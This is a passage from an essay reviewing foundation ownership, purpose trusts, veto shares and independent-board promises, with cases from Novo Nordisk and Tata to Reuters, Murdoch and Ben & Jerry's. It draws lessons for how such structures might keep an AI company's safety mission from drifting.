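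Thomsen and colleagues therefore looked separately at companies that had reached 30 years old. By age 60, 80% of the ordinary companies had disappeared, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This is a fairer comparison, but founders are unlikely to set up a foundation to preserve a company they expect to fail, and the researchers accept that founders choose the form because it suits the company. They also counted companies that merged into others as non-survivors. Danish foundations generally refuse to sell, so the survival curve partly measures that refusal.

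Refusing to sell matters for a company with a mission, because it closes off the takeover route to amoral drift. It may also explain part of the form's respectable financial record. Earlier studies, which Hansmann and Thomsen review, found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as others in Denmark, Germany and Sweden, although economic theory predicts that directors with no owners above them and no financial stake will run a company badly. Hansmann and Thomsen give three reasons for caution:

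- Foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable Danish companies that are for sale, which removes them from the comparison group.
- Foundations have little capital to spare, so their companies may take up only the best opportunities and earn a high average return while missing other worthwhile ones.
- Smaller foundation-owned companies tend to do worse than their rivals, and larger ones better.

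Tax may also have affected which companies are in the sample. Until 1987, Danish law let founders give shares to a foundation free of inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes, and some founders presumably cared more about the tax than about the mission.

Most of this evidence comes from one small, prosperous country with little corruption, and Thomsen is an author of much of it. His survey of research from elsewhere, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2018), notes that the form is common mainly in Northern Europe. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a comparison across 28 countries, in which foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance ratings. That is encouraging, but such ratings cover a wide mix of policies and practices, and a company could score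 well on them while selling a dangerous product. None of these studies counted how often a foundation gave up profit to prevent harm, the outcome that would matter most for AI.

### Managerial distance

If foundation ownership works at all, it should work better where the foundation's board is separate from the company's. At one extreme, the same people sit on both boards and the foundation has no staff or office. They are supervising themselves, so the foundation constrains them no more than a founder's own votes would constrain the founder. Hansmann and Thomsen found identical boards at 39% of the companies they studied.

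An earlier version of their research, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, used the term "managerial distance" for the separation between a foundation and its company. In the 2018 version they measured it in 110 Danish companies with an index worth up to five points. A foundation earned one point for each of the following:

- sharing no more than two directors with the company
- having outside co-owners, whether private or on the stock exchange
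- controlling more than one company
- having a different address from the company
- having a general charitable purpose

Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 5%. Companies that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned 6.4% on their assets, and the rest earned 3.8%. Hansmann and Thomsen warn against treating the second difference as the effect of removing one director, because the features tend to occur together.

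Profitable companies might simply be better able to afford separate offices and outside directors, so Hansmann and Thomsen reconstructed the index for 1998 at 84 of the companies. The 1998 index predicted profits in 2003 to 2008, whereas profits in 1998 predicted neither later profits nor a higher later index. That favours their explanation, though a single year's profits are a noisy measure. The relationship shrank and was no longer significant when they looked only at changes within each company. The structures hardly changed during the period, so that test had little variation to measure, but well-run companies may still differ from the others in some way the index doesn't capture.

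Greater distance also went with more frequent changes of chief executive. Each point on the index multiplied the odds of a change in a given year by about 1.6, and the effect was stronger where profits were poor. As in the other study, the data don't distinguish chief executives who were pushed out from those who retired.

Returns were highest where up to a quarter of the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, which on a typical board of six means one person or possibly two. Returns were lower where the boards shared no directors. Hansmann and Thomsen's explanation is that a guardian cannot know what is going on without somebody inside the company. An AI company's guardians would need such a person even more, because the company can decide to train or release a model before an outsider hears about it. Companies whose foundations had a full-time chief executive were less profitable,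 perhaps because that person came to identify with the company.

The Danish savings banks make a good contrast. A 1988 law allowed these cooperatives to become listed companies controlled by foundations, and the rules required more than half of a foundation's board to sit on the bank's board too. Of the 17 that converted, 6 survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' poor monitoring. In 2011 the Danish parliament removed the requirement for overlapping boards.

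Hansmann and Thomsen see another reason for the banks' failures. The directors of an ordinary industrial foundation often describe their job as carrying out the founder's wishes, as set down in the charter, and they may come to feel like the founder's heirs. The savings banks had no famous founder and had come under foundation ownership through a change in the law. Hansmann and Thomsen can't separate this effect from the effect of board overlap, and banks fail in a crisis for many reasons. Still, the idea suggests that a foundation set up by lawyers during a corporate restructuring may inspire less loyalty than one that a revered founder created for a purpose her successors admire.

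These results may not fully carry over to a safety mission. Hansmann and Thomsen think distance works partly because it forces directors to see the company's profits clearly. A share price does this every day, but no comparable number exists for safety. A distant board that watches a share price might protect profit better than the founder's purpose, unless someone gives it information about harm that is just as hard to ignore.

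### Novo Nordisk: a foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes against the company's board in the autumn of 2025. Novo Nordisk had been losing share of the American obesity market to Eli Lilly and to pharmacies that sold copies of its drugs, and its shares had fallen 36% since the start of the year. In May the board had removed the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen. The foundation and the board had at first disagreed about his removal, according to BioSpace's *Novo foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*.

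They then disagreed about who should sit on the board. Novo Nordisk (2025) said in October that its directors had proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, and that the foundation wanted a more extensive change. The directors cited the foundation's majority of the votes and called a special shareholders' meeting. Chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors announced that they would not stand for election. One shareholder-elected director, whom the company did not class as independent, stayed on with the four employee representatives.

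Lars Rebien Sørensen became chair of Novo Nordisk at the meeting on 14 November, according to the company's official resolutions. He had been its chief executive from 2000 to 2016 and remained chair of the foundation, a post he had held since 2018. Some investors protested, but they could not stop the appointment because the foundation controlled 77% of the votes.

Sørensen told investors that the old board had been too slow to recognise how the American market was changing. An analyst called the intervention "a bit of a coup", but Sørensen said he would rather not use that word. He stressed that the foundation supported the new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, and his plans, which included thousands of job cuts. The foundation was therefore overruling the board while leaving the managers in place.

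The change also reduced the distance between foundation and company. Only two of the five shareholder-elected directors now counted as independent, although the board aimed to have at least four independent members by March 2026. By Hansmann and Thomsen's count, one shared director is harmless, but Sørensen chaired both boards and had once run the company. He conceded that the foundation did not want this form of governance for the future, and planned to stay for two or three years.

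Sørensen was still chair at the annual meeting in March 2026, according to Novo Nordisk (2026). He also resisted investors' pressure to diversify after the company's setbacks. Bloomberg's *Novo Says Priority Is Obesity Despite Investor Calls to Expand* (2026) reported that he intended to catch up with Eli Lilly in obesity treatment first.

The company's results have since improved. In November 2026 it forecast that adjusted sales for the year would be within 2% of the previous year's, after warning of a fall of up to 6%, according to Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026). Adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was 34% higher than a year earlier. Much of the optimism came from a Wegovy pill that went on sale in the United States early in 2026. Drugs take years to develop, so the new board deserves little credit for the pill's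 existence, though perhaps some for how the company sold it.

More than a year after the vote, the foundation still has its majority, and the directors who left cannot force their way back. The foundation's power to replace the board held, but the foundation used it as an impatient investor would, to make the company compete harder. The case is good evidence that a foundation can remove directors who resist it within weeks and without a lawsuit, but it doesn't show whether the foundation would have acted if the company had been highly profitable and doing harm.

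### Tata: the trustees and the chairman

Hansmann and Thomsen regard the charities that control India's Tata group as industrial foundations in all but name. The charities, known collectively as Tata Trusts, own about two thirds of Tata Sons, the group's holding company. Ratan Tata led Tata Sons until 2012, when he handed over to Cyrus Mistry, whose family owned about 18% of the company. Ratan Tata stayed on as head of the trusts. In October 2016 the board of Tata Sons removed Mistry as chairman, and Ratan Tata temporarily replaced him.

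Mistry's family companies went to court, claiming the majority had oppressed minority shareholders. An appeal tribunal ordered his reinstatement in December 2019, but the Supreme Court suspended that order within weeks and ruled for Tata in March 2021. Mistry never got the job back, and his removal survived a far more serious legal challenge than anything at Novo Nordisk.

Tata Sons said it removed Mistry because its board had lost confidence in him, while he complained of interference by the trusts and of having to deal with loss-making projects he had inherited. The trusts may have been defending the group's traditions, or a former chairman may have been using them because he disliked his successor's decisions. At both Tata and Novo Nordisk, the person who led the foundation had previously run the business, which probably gave them the confidence to intervene. Their background also means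 that each foundation protected the judgment of an older generation of leaders against that of the next, which is valuable only if the older generation has stayed closer to the mission.

After Ratan Tata died in October 2024, his half-brother Noel Tata took over the trusts, and the trustees began to quarrel. In September 2025 a majority refused to renew trustee Vijay Singh as their representative on the board of Tata Sons. A few weeks later Mehli Mistry, who had been among Singh's opponents, lost his own trusteeship when colleagues declined to renew it. A foundation has no shareholders who could settle such a split by a vote, so the larger faction on its board can decide who remains a trustee.

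### Zeiss and Carlsberg: foundations that loosened the founder's rules

Foundations have also relaxed the rules that founders left them. The physicist Ernst Abbe, a partner in the German optics firm Carl Zeiss, created the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889 and wrote detailed statutes for it in 1896. He capped top managers' pay at ten times an average worker's and gave employees rights to paid holidays and pensions that were unusual at the time. He was trying to bind the company's conduct as well as its ownership, so his statutes are a closer precedent for an AI safety charter than Hempel's.

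Abbe's design was unusual in that the optics firm and its sister company, the glassmaker Schott, were legally part of the foundation, so it had no shares in them to vote. In 2004 a reform of the statutes turned both businesses into stock corporations with the foundation as sole shareholder. This abandoned part of Abbe's plan, but it would be unfair to call it drift, because it created the kind of separation between owner and company that Hansmann and Thomsen associate with better supervision.

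The Carlsberg Foundation had a more obvious temptation to loosen its own rules. Its charter required it to own a majority of the brewery's share capital. This limited how much new equity the company could raise, because the foundation would have had to buy more than half of every issue. In 2007, while Carlsberg and Heineken were trying to buy the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle, the foundation changed the rule so that it needed only a quarter of the capital, provided that it kept at least 51% of the votes. The two brewers completed the takeover in 2008, and Carlsberg sold new shares to help pay for its part.

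The Carlsberg Foundation's own guardians overrode the old ownership rule. They kept control of the company with less of the foundation's money invested in it, which brought Carlsberg closer to the arrangement at Novo Nordisk. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, returns were highest where the foundation held between half and three quarters of the equity, so the old rule may have had some merit. But keeping it would have meant giving up the acquisition, and the foundation's charter required it to look after the brewery as well as own it.

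The pressure on such a rule would be much greater at an AI company. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits only companies with enough equity and cash flow to fund most of their own growth. Carlsberg was a profitable brewery that wanted to make one large acquisition, whereas an AI developer that depends on outside capital, as OpenAI came to, has to ask its foundation for the same concession every time it raises money.

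## Purpose trusts and veto shares

An American founder who can't leave a company to a foundation can instead put the company's voting shares in a trust. In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds property and must manage it for somebody else, while in a purpose trust, the trustee manages it for a stated aim and there are no named beneficiaries. A purpose trust isn't a charity, so the 1969 limit on private foundations' business holdings doesn't apply to it, but it also doesn't get a charity's tax exemptions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust.

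### Why a trust normally needs a beneficiary

A trustee could neglect the property or take it for himself. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries guard against this because they have money at stake and can sue. Judges were reluctant to uphold a trust without beneficiaries because nobody could hold the trustee to its terms. English law has made an exception for charitable trusts since 1601. The public benefits from them, and in most American states the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf.

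Gary (2025), in *The Oregon Stewardship Trust*, describes how courts treated trusts whose purposes were neither private nor charitable. People left money for the upkeep of their own graves, for masses or for the care of a pet. One trust was to buy sweets for schoolchildren, which a court considered kind but not charitable. Courts struck down many of these trusts and tolerated others as "honorary" trusts, in which the trustee could carry out the dead person's wishes but had no duty to. A trust that held a profit-making company for the sake of its mission would have faced the same difficulty.

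### Trusts for a purpose

Many American states have since adopted a model law that permits purpose trusts, but Gary thinks its drafters were probably not considering businesses. The Pennsylvania Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, for example, limits enforcement of such a trust to 21 years. Some states also let courts remove property they think the trust's purpose doesn't require. Neither rule suits a founder who wants guardians to control a growing company long after she has gone.

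Delaware has dropped these restrictions. Under its current statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a trust is valid for any declared purpose that isn't impossible to achieve. An "enforcer" takes the beneficiary's place and can sue the trustees if they neglect the purpose. The founder can name one in the trust document. If she doesn't, or if the last enforcer stops serving, Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint one.

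The trust document can also give one person, such as a friend of the founder, the exclusive right to sue the trustees over the purpose. This enforcer would normally owe a fiduciary duty to do the job properly, but the document can waive that as well. The Court of Chancery can remove an enforcer who is unfit or unwilling to act, but somebody usually has to ask it to. Under the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*, the founder and the trust's other officeholders can ask, including the trustees whom the enforcer is supposed to watch. Outsiders with a special interest in the purpose can ask too, unless the founder has ruled that out.

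Organically Grown Company, a produce distributor in Oregon with about 200 employees, set up a Delaware trust in 2018. Its founders wanted to retire without selling to a buyer who didn't care about organic farming. According to Purpose Foundation's *Steward-ownership* (2021), a guidebook for lawyers, groups such as farmers, employees, customers and investors elect a protector committee, which elects the company's board. A professional trustee handles the administration.

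According to the guidebook, either the protector committee or the company's own board appoints and removes the enforcer in such trusts. An enforcer may therefore owe the job to the people he would have to confront. Organically Grown's elections are probably a better protection than its enforcer, because they would fail only if several groups with different interests drifted in the same direction. Those groups would also notice drift in the company sooner, since they trade with it every day.

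### How a founder can change an irrevocable trust

Lawyers call a trust irrevocable when the founder can't simply take the property back. But in Delaware, the people involved can still rewrite an irrevocable trust without a court during the founder's lifetime, even in a way that defeats its main purpose. The founder, every serving fiduciary and every beneficiary must each agree in writing or state in writing that they don't object. A Delaware court can change a trust's purpose only if the purpose has become unlawful or the trust no longer serves any purpose.

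A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so any serving enforcers must consent to a change to the trust instead, unless the trust document says otherwise. If no enforcer is serving and the trust has no other fiduciaries, the founder and the trustees can make the change together.

A founder whose values have drifted can't modify the trust alone. Any trustee can block the change, since Delaware law doesn't require trustees to agree. But she may have chosen the trustees for their loyalty or kept the power to replace them. The rule is stricter after her death, when the survivors can't privately agree to a change that violates a material purpose of the trust. The protection is therefore weakest while the founder is alive, which is when an AI company is most likely to need it. A founder can remove this weakness by stating in the trust document that nobody may modify it by consent, so anyone judging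 such a trust should check for that provision first.

### Veto shares

A veto share, also known as a golden share, is a cheaper device. The name "golden share" goes back to the 1980s, when the British government kept special shares in companies it was privatising. The Purpose Foundation, a nonprofit, now promotes the device as part of "steward ownership", in which people close to a company keep the votes and use profits mainly to further its purpose.

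A typical steward-owned company has three kinds of share. Managers and employees hold voting shares that pay no dividends, and pass them to their successors at a nominal price. An independent foundation holds the veto share. Investors hold shares with no ordinary votes and a capped return. At Sharetribe, a Finnish company that makes software for online marketplaces, investors paid €20 a share, and the company must use 40% of its annual profits to buy those shares back at €100 each.

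Thomas (2022), in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, examined the charters of the only two American companies then using the model, the clothing maker Ziel and the art seller Creative Action Network. The holder of the veto share can block:

- a sale or liquidation of the company
- a change to the public benefit stated in its charter
- a change to the rights attached to its shares, including any grant of votes to outsiders

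The holder of a veto share must be a trust, foundation or tax-exempt body whose decision-makers gain nothing from how they use the veto. Its rules must also commit it to steward ownership. Thomas finds such a holder easier to trust when its rules require it to refuse, because a holder with discretion needs good judgment, which it can lose when its staff changes.

The holder of a veto share can't initiate action, though. It has no say in daily operations, so it can't order safer products or stop dangerous ones. Some companies let the holder appoint or approve managers' successors, but the standard veto share doesn't include that power. Managers who have lost interest in the mission can ignore the charter without changing it.

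Thomas's main cautionary example is Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods that went public in 2015. Two years later, after investors complained about slow growth, its board replaced the chief executive with a former eBay executive. The company shortened its mission statement to "keep commerce human", disbanded the team that looked after its values, and later let its certification as a socially responsible business lapse. A veto share could have prevented Etsy from giving outside investors votes, which might have been enough to protect its mission. But if Etsy's own managers had wanted the later changes, the holder of the share could have done little to stop them.

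A founder could add decisions to the veto list, such as the release of a powerful AI model. The holder would then need expertise and inside information, and would have to judge risk instead of simply refusing.

Thomas also worries that the model entrenches managers, since investors can't vote to replace them. One proposed remedy is to write measures of social performance into the company's rules and let investors vote for directors if the company misses them. That might work for a clothing maker that promises to use biodegradable materials, but safety has no such agreed measure.

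Raising money is another obstacle. Ziel's founder said many investors were reluctant to fund a company where they had no votes. The model also carried some legal risk, since no court had ruled on it as a whole when Thomas was writing.

### Patagonia: the founder gives up the money

In September 2022 Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, announced that his family had given it away. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, which make up 2% of the company. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental causes, received the other 98%, which carries no votes. Fortune (2022) valued Holdfast's stake at around $3 billion. Each year Patagonia pays Holdfast whatever profit it doesn't reinvest or keep in reserve.

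Bosch has had a similar division since 1964. Its charitable foundation is entitled to 92% of the dividends and has no votes, while a separate partnership has 93% of the votes and receives no dividends. In both companies, most of the votes belong to a body whose members don't get richer when profits rise, and the charity entitled to most of the dividends can't vote to raise them.

Patagonia's trust must approve the company's board members and any change to its charter, which includes the company's purpose and its promise to give 1% of sales to environmental groups. Chouinard (2022) wrote in *Earth is now our only shareholder* that the trust ensures the company's commitment to its purpose "forever".

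According to the same announcement, the family would guide the trust, "electing and overseeing its leadership". Family members would also stay on Patagonia's board and guide Holdfast's giving. The law firm Withers' commentary, *Clothing company Patagonia is gifted to non-profit the Holdfast Collective* (2022), concluded that decisions remained fundamentally with the founder and his family.

The Chouinard family gave up a fortune, and with it the usual reason for selling out, but it kept the power to choose the people who decide what the trust's purpose requires. The trust could be a strong check on Patagonia's chief executive, who isn't a Chouinard, but it is a weak check on the family, because a later generation that came to believe saving the planet required something quite different could choose trustees who agreed.

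In *A win for capitalism but a mixed bag for stakeholder governance*, Fifty by Fifty asked what would happen if family members serving as trustees died, lost interest or clashed with the company's managers, and whether the trust could ever sell its shares. Chouinard's announcement did not answer these questions. As far as is publicly known, the trust has not yet been tested.

### Reuters: the guardians waive the limit

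The Reuters Founders Share is a much older veto share, and its holders have had to make a real decision. In 1941 the British newspaper groups that owned the Reuters news agency agreed on the Trust Principles to protect its independence. The first was that Reuters should never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction". The others committed the agency to maintaining its integrity and freedom from bias, supplying reliable news, considering the many interests it served, and developing its business.

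When Reuters went public in 1984, its rules prevented any shareholder from owning 15% or more. A separate company, run by trustees, received a single Founders Share that could outvote all the others if anyone tried to take control.

In 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson proposed to buy Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the merged business, which was the kind of control the ownership limit was meant to prevent. The trustees waived the limit for Woodbridge, and in return Thomson agreed to apply the Trust Principles to the whole merged company. The trustees' chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the future of Reuters came before the principles, because they would mean nothing if Reuters was too weak to survive by itself.

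Woodbridge and the Thomson family now own 70.56% of the common shares, according to a filing by Thomson Reuters. The guardians are still in place. Thomson Reuters (2026) announced in January that the board of the Founders Share Company had chosen one of its directors, Stephen Toope, as the new chairman. The principle against control by a single interest also remains, even though one family controls the company.

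The trustees who guarded the ownership limit overrode it themselves, much as the Carlsberg Foundation's board relaxed its founder's rule. They may have been right. A rich family with a long horizon could protect a newsroom better than scattered shareholders would, and the trustees used their consent to extend the other principles to Thomson's businesses. But they could only accept the merger or refuse it and take the blame if Reuters declined, because they had no power to raise money or choose a different strategy. Guardians whose only power is a veto will find it hard to keep using it when leaders say the company's survival is at stake.

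### The Scott Trust: what a purpose leaves out

The Scott Trust dates from 1936, and its purpose was to secure the finances and editorial independence of the Guardian newspaper "in perpetuity". In October 2008 the trustees turned it into a limited company to preserve that purpose. Ponsford (2008), in *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years*, quotes their explanation that a non-charitable trust has a finite life and a company does not. However, members of a British company can normally rewrite its articles with a three-quarters vote, so they could later remove any protections written there unless the articles set a stricter requirement.

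The wording of the purpose became important in September 2024, when it emerged that The Guardian's parent company, which the Scott Trust owns, was considering selling The Observer to Tortoise Media, a company only five years old. The parent had bought The Observer, a Sunday newspaper, in 1993. Journalists at both newspapers passed a vote of no confidence in the trust's board. More than 80 cultural figures signed a letter accusing it of betraying liberal journalism, according to Press Gazette's *Scott Trust appoints 13th member as it nears crucial Observer sale decision*.

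About 500 journalists then went on strike for two days in December. Ponsford reported in *Scott Trust approves sale of The Observer to Tortoise Media* that the board approved the sale as the strike was ending. The trust stayed involved, receiving a 9% stake in Tortoise and committing £5 million to it, according to ABC News' *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold*.

The wording of the trust's object supports the board's position, because it names only the Guardian and makes the promotion of liberal journalism elsewhere a subsidiary aim. Notes of a trust meeting from the year of the purchase, described in Ponsford's *Observer falls outside Scott Trust’s ‘core responsibilities’, minutes from 1993 suggest*, also support this reading. The protesters, who were staff and readers, thought the trust had a broader purpose. They weren't its beneficiaries, and they relied on public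 pressure and a strike.

The board and the company's managers agreed on the sale, so it doesn't test whether the Scott Trust can restrain a leader. It does suggest that founders should choose carefully what they name in a company's purpose. If an AI company's purpose mentioned one laboratory or one kind of model, its guardians would have an easy excuse to give up whatever came later.

### The Murdoch family trust: buying out the objectors

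Unlike a purpose trust, Rupert Murdoch's family trust had beneficiaries and existed to pass on wealth and control. It is still the best recent test of how binding an "irrevocable" trust is, because Murdoch, its founder, tried to change it against the wishes of people who could contest the change.

Rupert Murdoch set up the Murdoch family trust in 1999, according to Law&Crime. It came to hold the family's controlling stakes in Fox Corporation, which owns Fox News, and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal. After his death, his four oldest children would have equal votes. His two youngest daughters, Grace and Chloe, were beneficiaries without votes, as the Centre for Media Transition (2025) notes. Prudence, Elisabeth and James, who were less conservative than their father, could therefore outvote Lachlan, whom he had chosen to run the companies.

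Late in 2023 Murdoch, then 92, asked a Nevada court to let him give Lachlan exclusive control. The trust allowed changes only if he made them in good faith and for the benefit of its beneficiaries. He therefore argued that Lachlan's control would benefit all his children financially, because a shift in the companies' politics could reduce the companies' value (Fortune, 2024). The argument was not absurd, given Fox's audience, but three of the four children with a vote opposed the change.

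Murdoch's aims for the companies may not have changed since 1999, but he had changed his mind about who should control them, and he thought his other children would abandon what he had built. A founder who wants to rewrite a constraint can often describe the change as a defence of the mission.

A probate commissioner, Edmund Gorman, heard seven days of evidence in private and ruled against Murdoch in December 2024. He found that father and son had acted in "bad faith". He called their plan a "carefully crafted charade" to make Lachlan's position permanent regardless of the effect on the companies or the beneficiaries, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The ruling still had to go to a district judge, according to Plunkett Cooney's *Murdoch Case Illustrates Difficulty of Unwinding Irrevocable Trusts*, and Murdoch's side planned to appeal.

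The Murdoch family settled in September 2025. Prudence, Elisabeth and James gave up their interests for about $1.1 billion each, and Lachlan became sole decision-maker for the trust that controls the companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Murdoch’s $3.3 Billion Succession Deal Hands Lachlan Control* (2025). Capital Brief's *Lachlan Murdoch wins control over family trust after succession battle* reported that the money came from selling about 16.9 million Fox shares and 14.2 million News Corp shares. A new trust for Lachlan, Grace and Chloe will last until 2050, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The old one was due to expire in 2030.

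The siblings had a right that their father couldn't remove alone, and they used it to defeat his amendment in court. Nine months after the ruling, they accepted a paid settlement that gave him what the amendment had not. By the one-year test, the constraint was overridden, although the people it protected agreed to the terms. Making the trust irrevocable stopped Murdoch from changing it by himself, but it couldn't prevent a deal among everyone entitled to object.

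The siblings could resist because the amendment would have taken away their future votes. As beneficiaries, they had standing (the right to take part in the case) and enough at stake to pay for a long fight. They could also sell that stake. The enforcer of a purpose trust has no such interest to sell, and would ordinarily breach a fiduciary duty by taking money to abandon the purpose. But an enforcer may be much less willing to spend seven days in a Nevada courtroom opposing the founder, because the enforcer loses nothing personally if the founder wins.

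## Independent boards promised when a company is sold

A founder who sells her whole company has no voting shares left to put in a trust, but before she signs, she can ask the buyer to promise that an independent board will keep control of some part of the company's conduct. Buyers tend to agree when the founder's reputation is much of what they are paying for, or when a regulator or a reluctant family could block the sale.

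Such a promise usually gives the independent body a say over one subject, such as a newspaper's editors, a brand's social mission or the ethics of a technology. The buyer still controls the budget, chooses the chief executive and can reorganise or resell the business. The trustees of the Reuters Founders Share have a share with votes attached, but these independent directors normally have only the buyer's promise, made to a company that the buyer owns once the sale closes.

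### What Unilever promised Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it made an unusually detailed promise of an independent board. The merger agreement, attached to co-founder Ben Cohen's court filing, *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022), provided for eleven directors. Unilever chose one, an outside company called Meadowbrook Lane chose two, and the chief executive had a seat. The other seven, the "Class I" directors, nominated their own successors each year, and Unilever had to elect their nominees. Unilever could remove a Class I director only if a majority of the seven asked it to in writing.

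The agreement divided authority by subject:

| Subject | Independent board | Unilever |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | Had "primary responsibility" | Promised not to stop the company from meeting its obligations |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | Could block the chief executive if a majority reasonably found a plan inconsistent with the brand's integrity | Had no listed veto |
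| Chief executive | Sent up to two representatives to discuss the choice | Appointed, paid and removed |
| Annual business plan | Took part in negotiations | Decided if they failed |
| Charitable giving, starting at $1.1 million a year and rising with prices and sales | Divided up the money | After ten years, could stop if it reasonably objected to the work of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity |
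| Finance, operations and everything else | Had no power | Had primary responsibility |

The Class I directors had enough seats to block the chief executive by themselves. Enforcing the agreement was harder because it was between Ben & Jerry's and a Unilever subsidiary, which owned and controlled Ben & Jerry's after the sale.

The drafters had seen this problem and let individuals enforce some of the clauses. Two named people, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, could sue jointly over promises to keep paying a living wage and to stay in Vermont for at least five years, and Unilever had to cover their reasonable legal fees. Directors could sue if Unilever removed one of them improperly. Nobody received a similar right to enforce the social mission and brand clauses.

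For two decades this mattered little. The board prevented the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards excluding genetically modified ones, according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The brief comes from people who were suing Unilever, so it presents the board's record favorably, but these would be real victories over an owner's wish to cut costs. It also quotes the Unilever lawyer Ronald Soiefer on why the board's permanence set the deal apart: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

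### The West Bank decision

In July 2020 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and it announced this a year later. The agreement had put the board in charge of the social mission and Unilever in charge of operations, but a choice about where to sell involves both. When a shareholder sued Unilever for not disclosing the boycott sooner, Judge Lorna Schofield ruled that Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry it out, according to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*. The same ambiguity would arise at an AI company that put a board in charge of safety and its owner in charge of product launches, since delaying a model involves both.

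Unilever bypassed the board in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to the local licensee, Avi Zinger, who continued selling in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's sued that July, arguing that the sale violated the merger agreement (DiNapoli and Stempel, 2022). In August Judge Andrew Carter refused to halt the sales. He called the supposed harm, such as Zinger's company using the brand to promote a contrary message, "too speculative", according to Food Dive.

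The two sides settled in December 2022, and the sales the directors had opposed continued. By the plaintiffs' account, Unilever agreed to respect the powers the board already had on paper, to give $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers.

### Statements, the chief executive and the founders

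The settlement lasted less than two years before the directors went back to court in November 2024. They complained that Unilever had blocked donations to Jewish Voice for Peace and the Council on American-Islamic Relations (Fortune, 2024). They also alleged that Unilever had stopped the company from calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, and had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they went ahead. They later said that Unilever blocked a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 because it named him.

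The merger agreement left Unilever with power over the job of the chief executive, Dave Stever. The board could decide what the company should say, but it relied on Stever to carry out its decisions. According to the plaintiffs' brief, Unilever's head of ice cream, Peter ter Kulve, told Stever in February 2024 to fix his board, and added, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." In March 2025 Unilever told the board it intended to replace Stever and gave it four days to respond. The directors called this a breach of Unilever's duty to consult them in good faith. According to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026), Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said Stever had resigned voluntarily.

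Even if the directors are right about every detail, a duty to consult would not have let them keep him. If directors can't protect the person who carries out their decisions, that person will probably listen more carefully to someone else.

The founders had no formal power left. Jerry Greenfield quit in September 2025 after 47 years, saying the company had lost its independence to speak up on social issues, as Chapman (2025) reported in *Jerry of Ben & Jerry’s quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed ‘independence’*. Cohen kept fighting, and in June 2026 he said the brand's new owner was in the "process of destroying" its future, according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026).

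### After the spin-off

That new owner was the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever spun off on 6 December 2025 with ter Kulve as its chief executive. Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change Ben & Jerry's governance. Within ten days it introduced new eligibility rules for directors, including a nine-year term limit that counted time already served. Ben & Jerry's (2025) announced the changes as a way to "preserve and enhance the brand's historical social mission".

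Mittal lost her seat immediately. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The term limit accounted for only three of the departures. The new rules also required directors to sign a code of conduct, which the plaintiffs said would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and social media. The independent directors had nominated Chris Miller, a former head of the company's social mission. Ter Kulve at first welcomed him to the board, but Magnum later refused to seat him.

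The merger agreement prohibited Magnum from removing independent directors unless their colleagues requested it, and it set no maximum term. Magnum argued that it had lawfully amended the bylaws to change the qualifications for the job. VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* quotes a Magnum statement calling the changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". If a court accepts this argument, a promise not to remove directors offers very little protection unless it also covers the rules on who may serve.

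On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and the limits on the directors' right to sue, but ruled that their powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry’s", according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). Because of the gap the drafters left in 2000, most of the case ended without a trial on whether Unilever had censored anyone.

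He let the former directors challenge the new eligibility rules, which concern the only part of the board's protection that individual directors had a written right to enforce. He also let claims over missed settlement payments proceed. So the directors could still win back their seats, or at least get a ruling that Magnum broke its promise.

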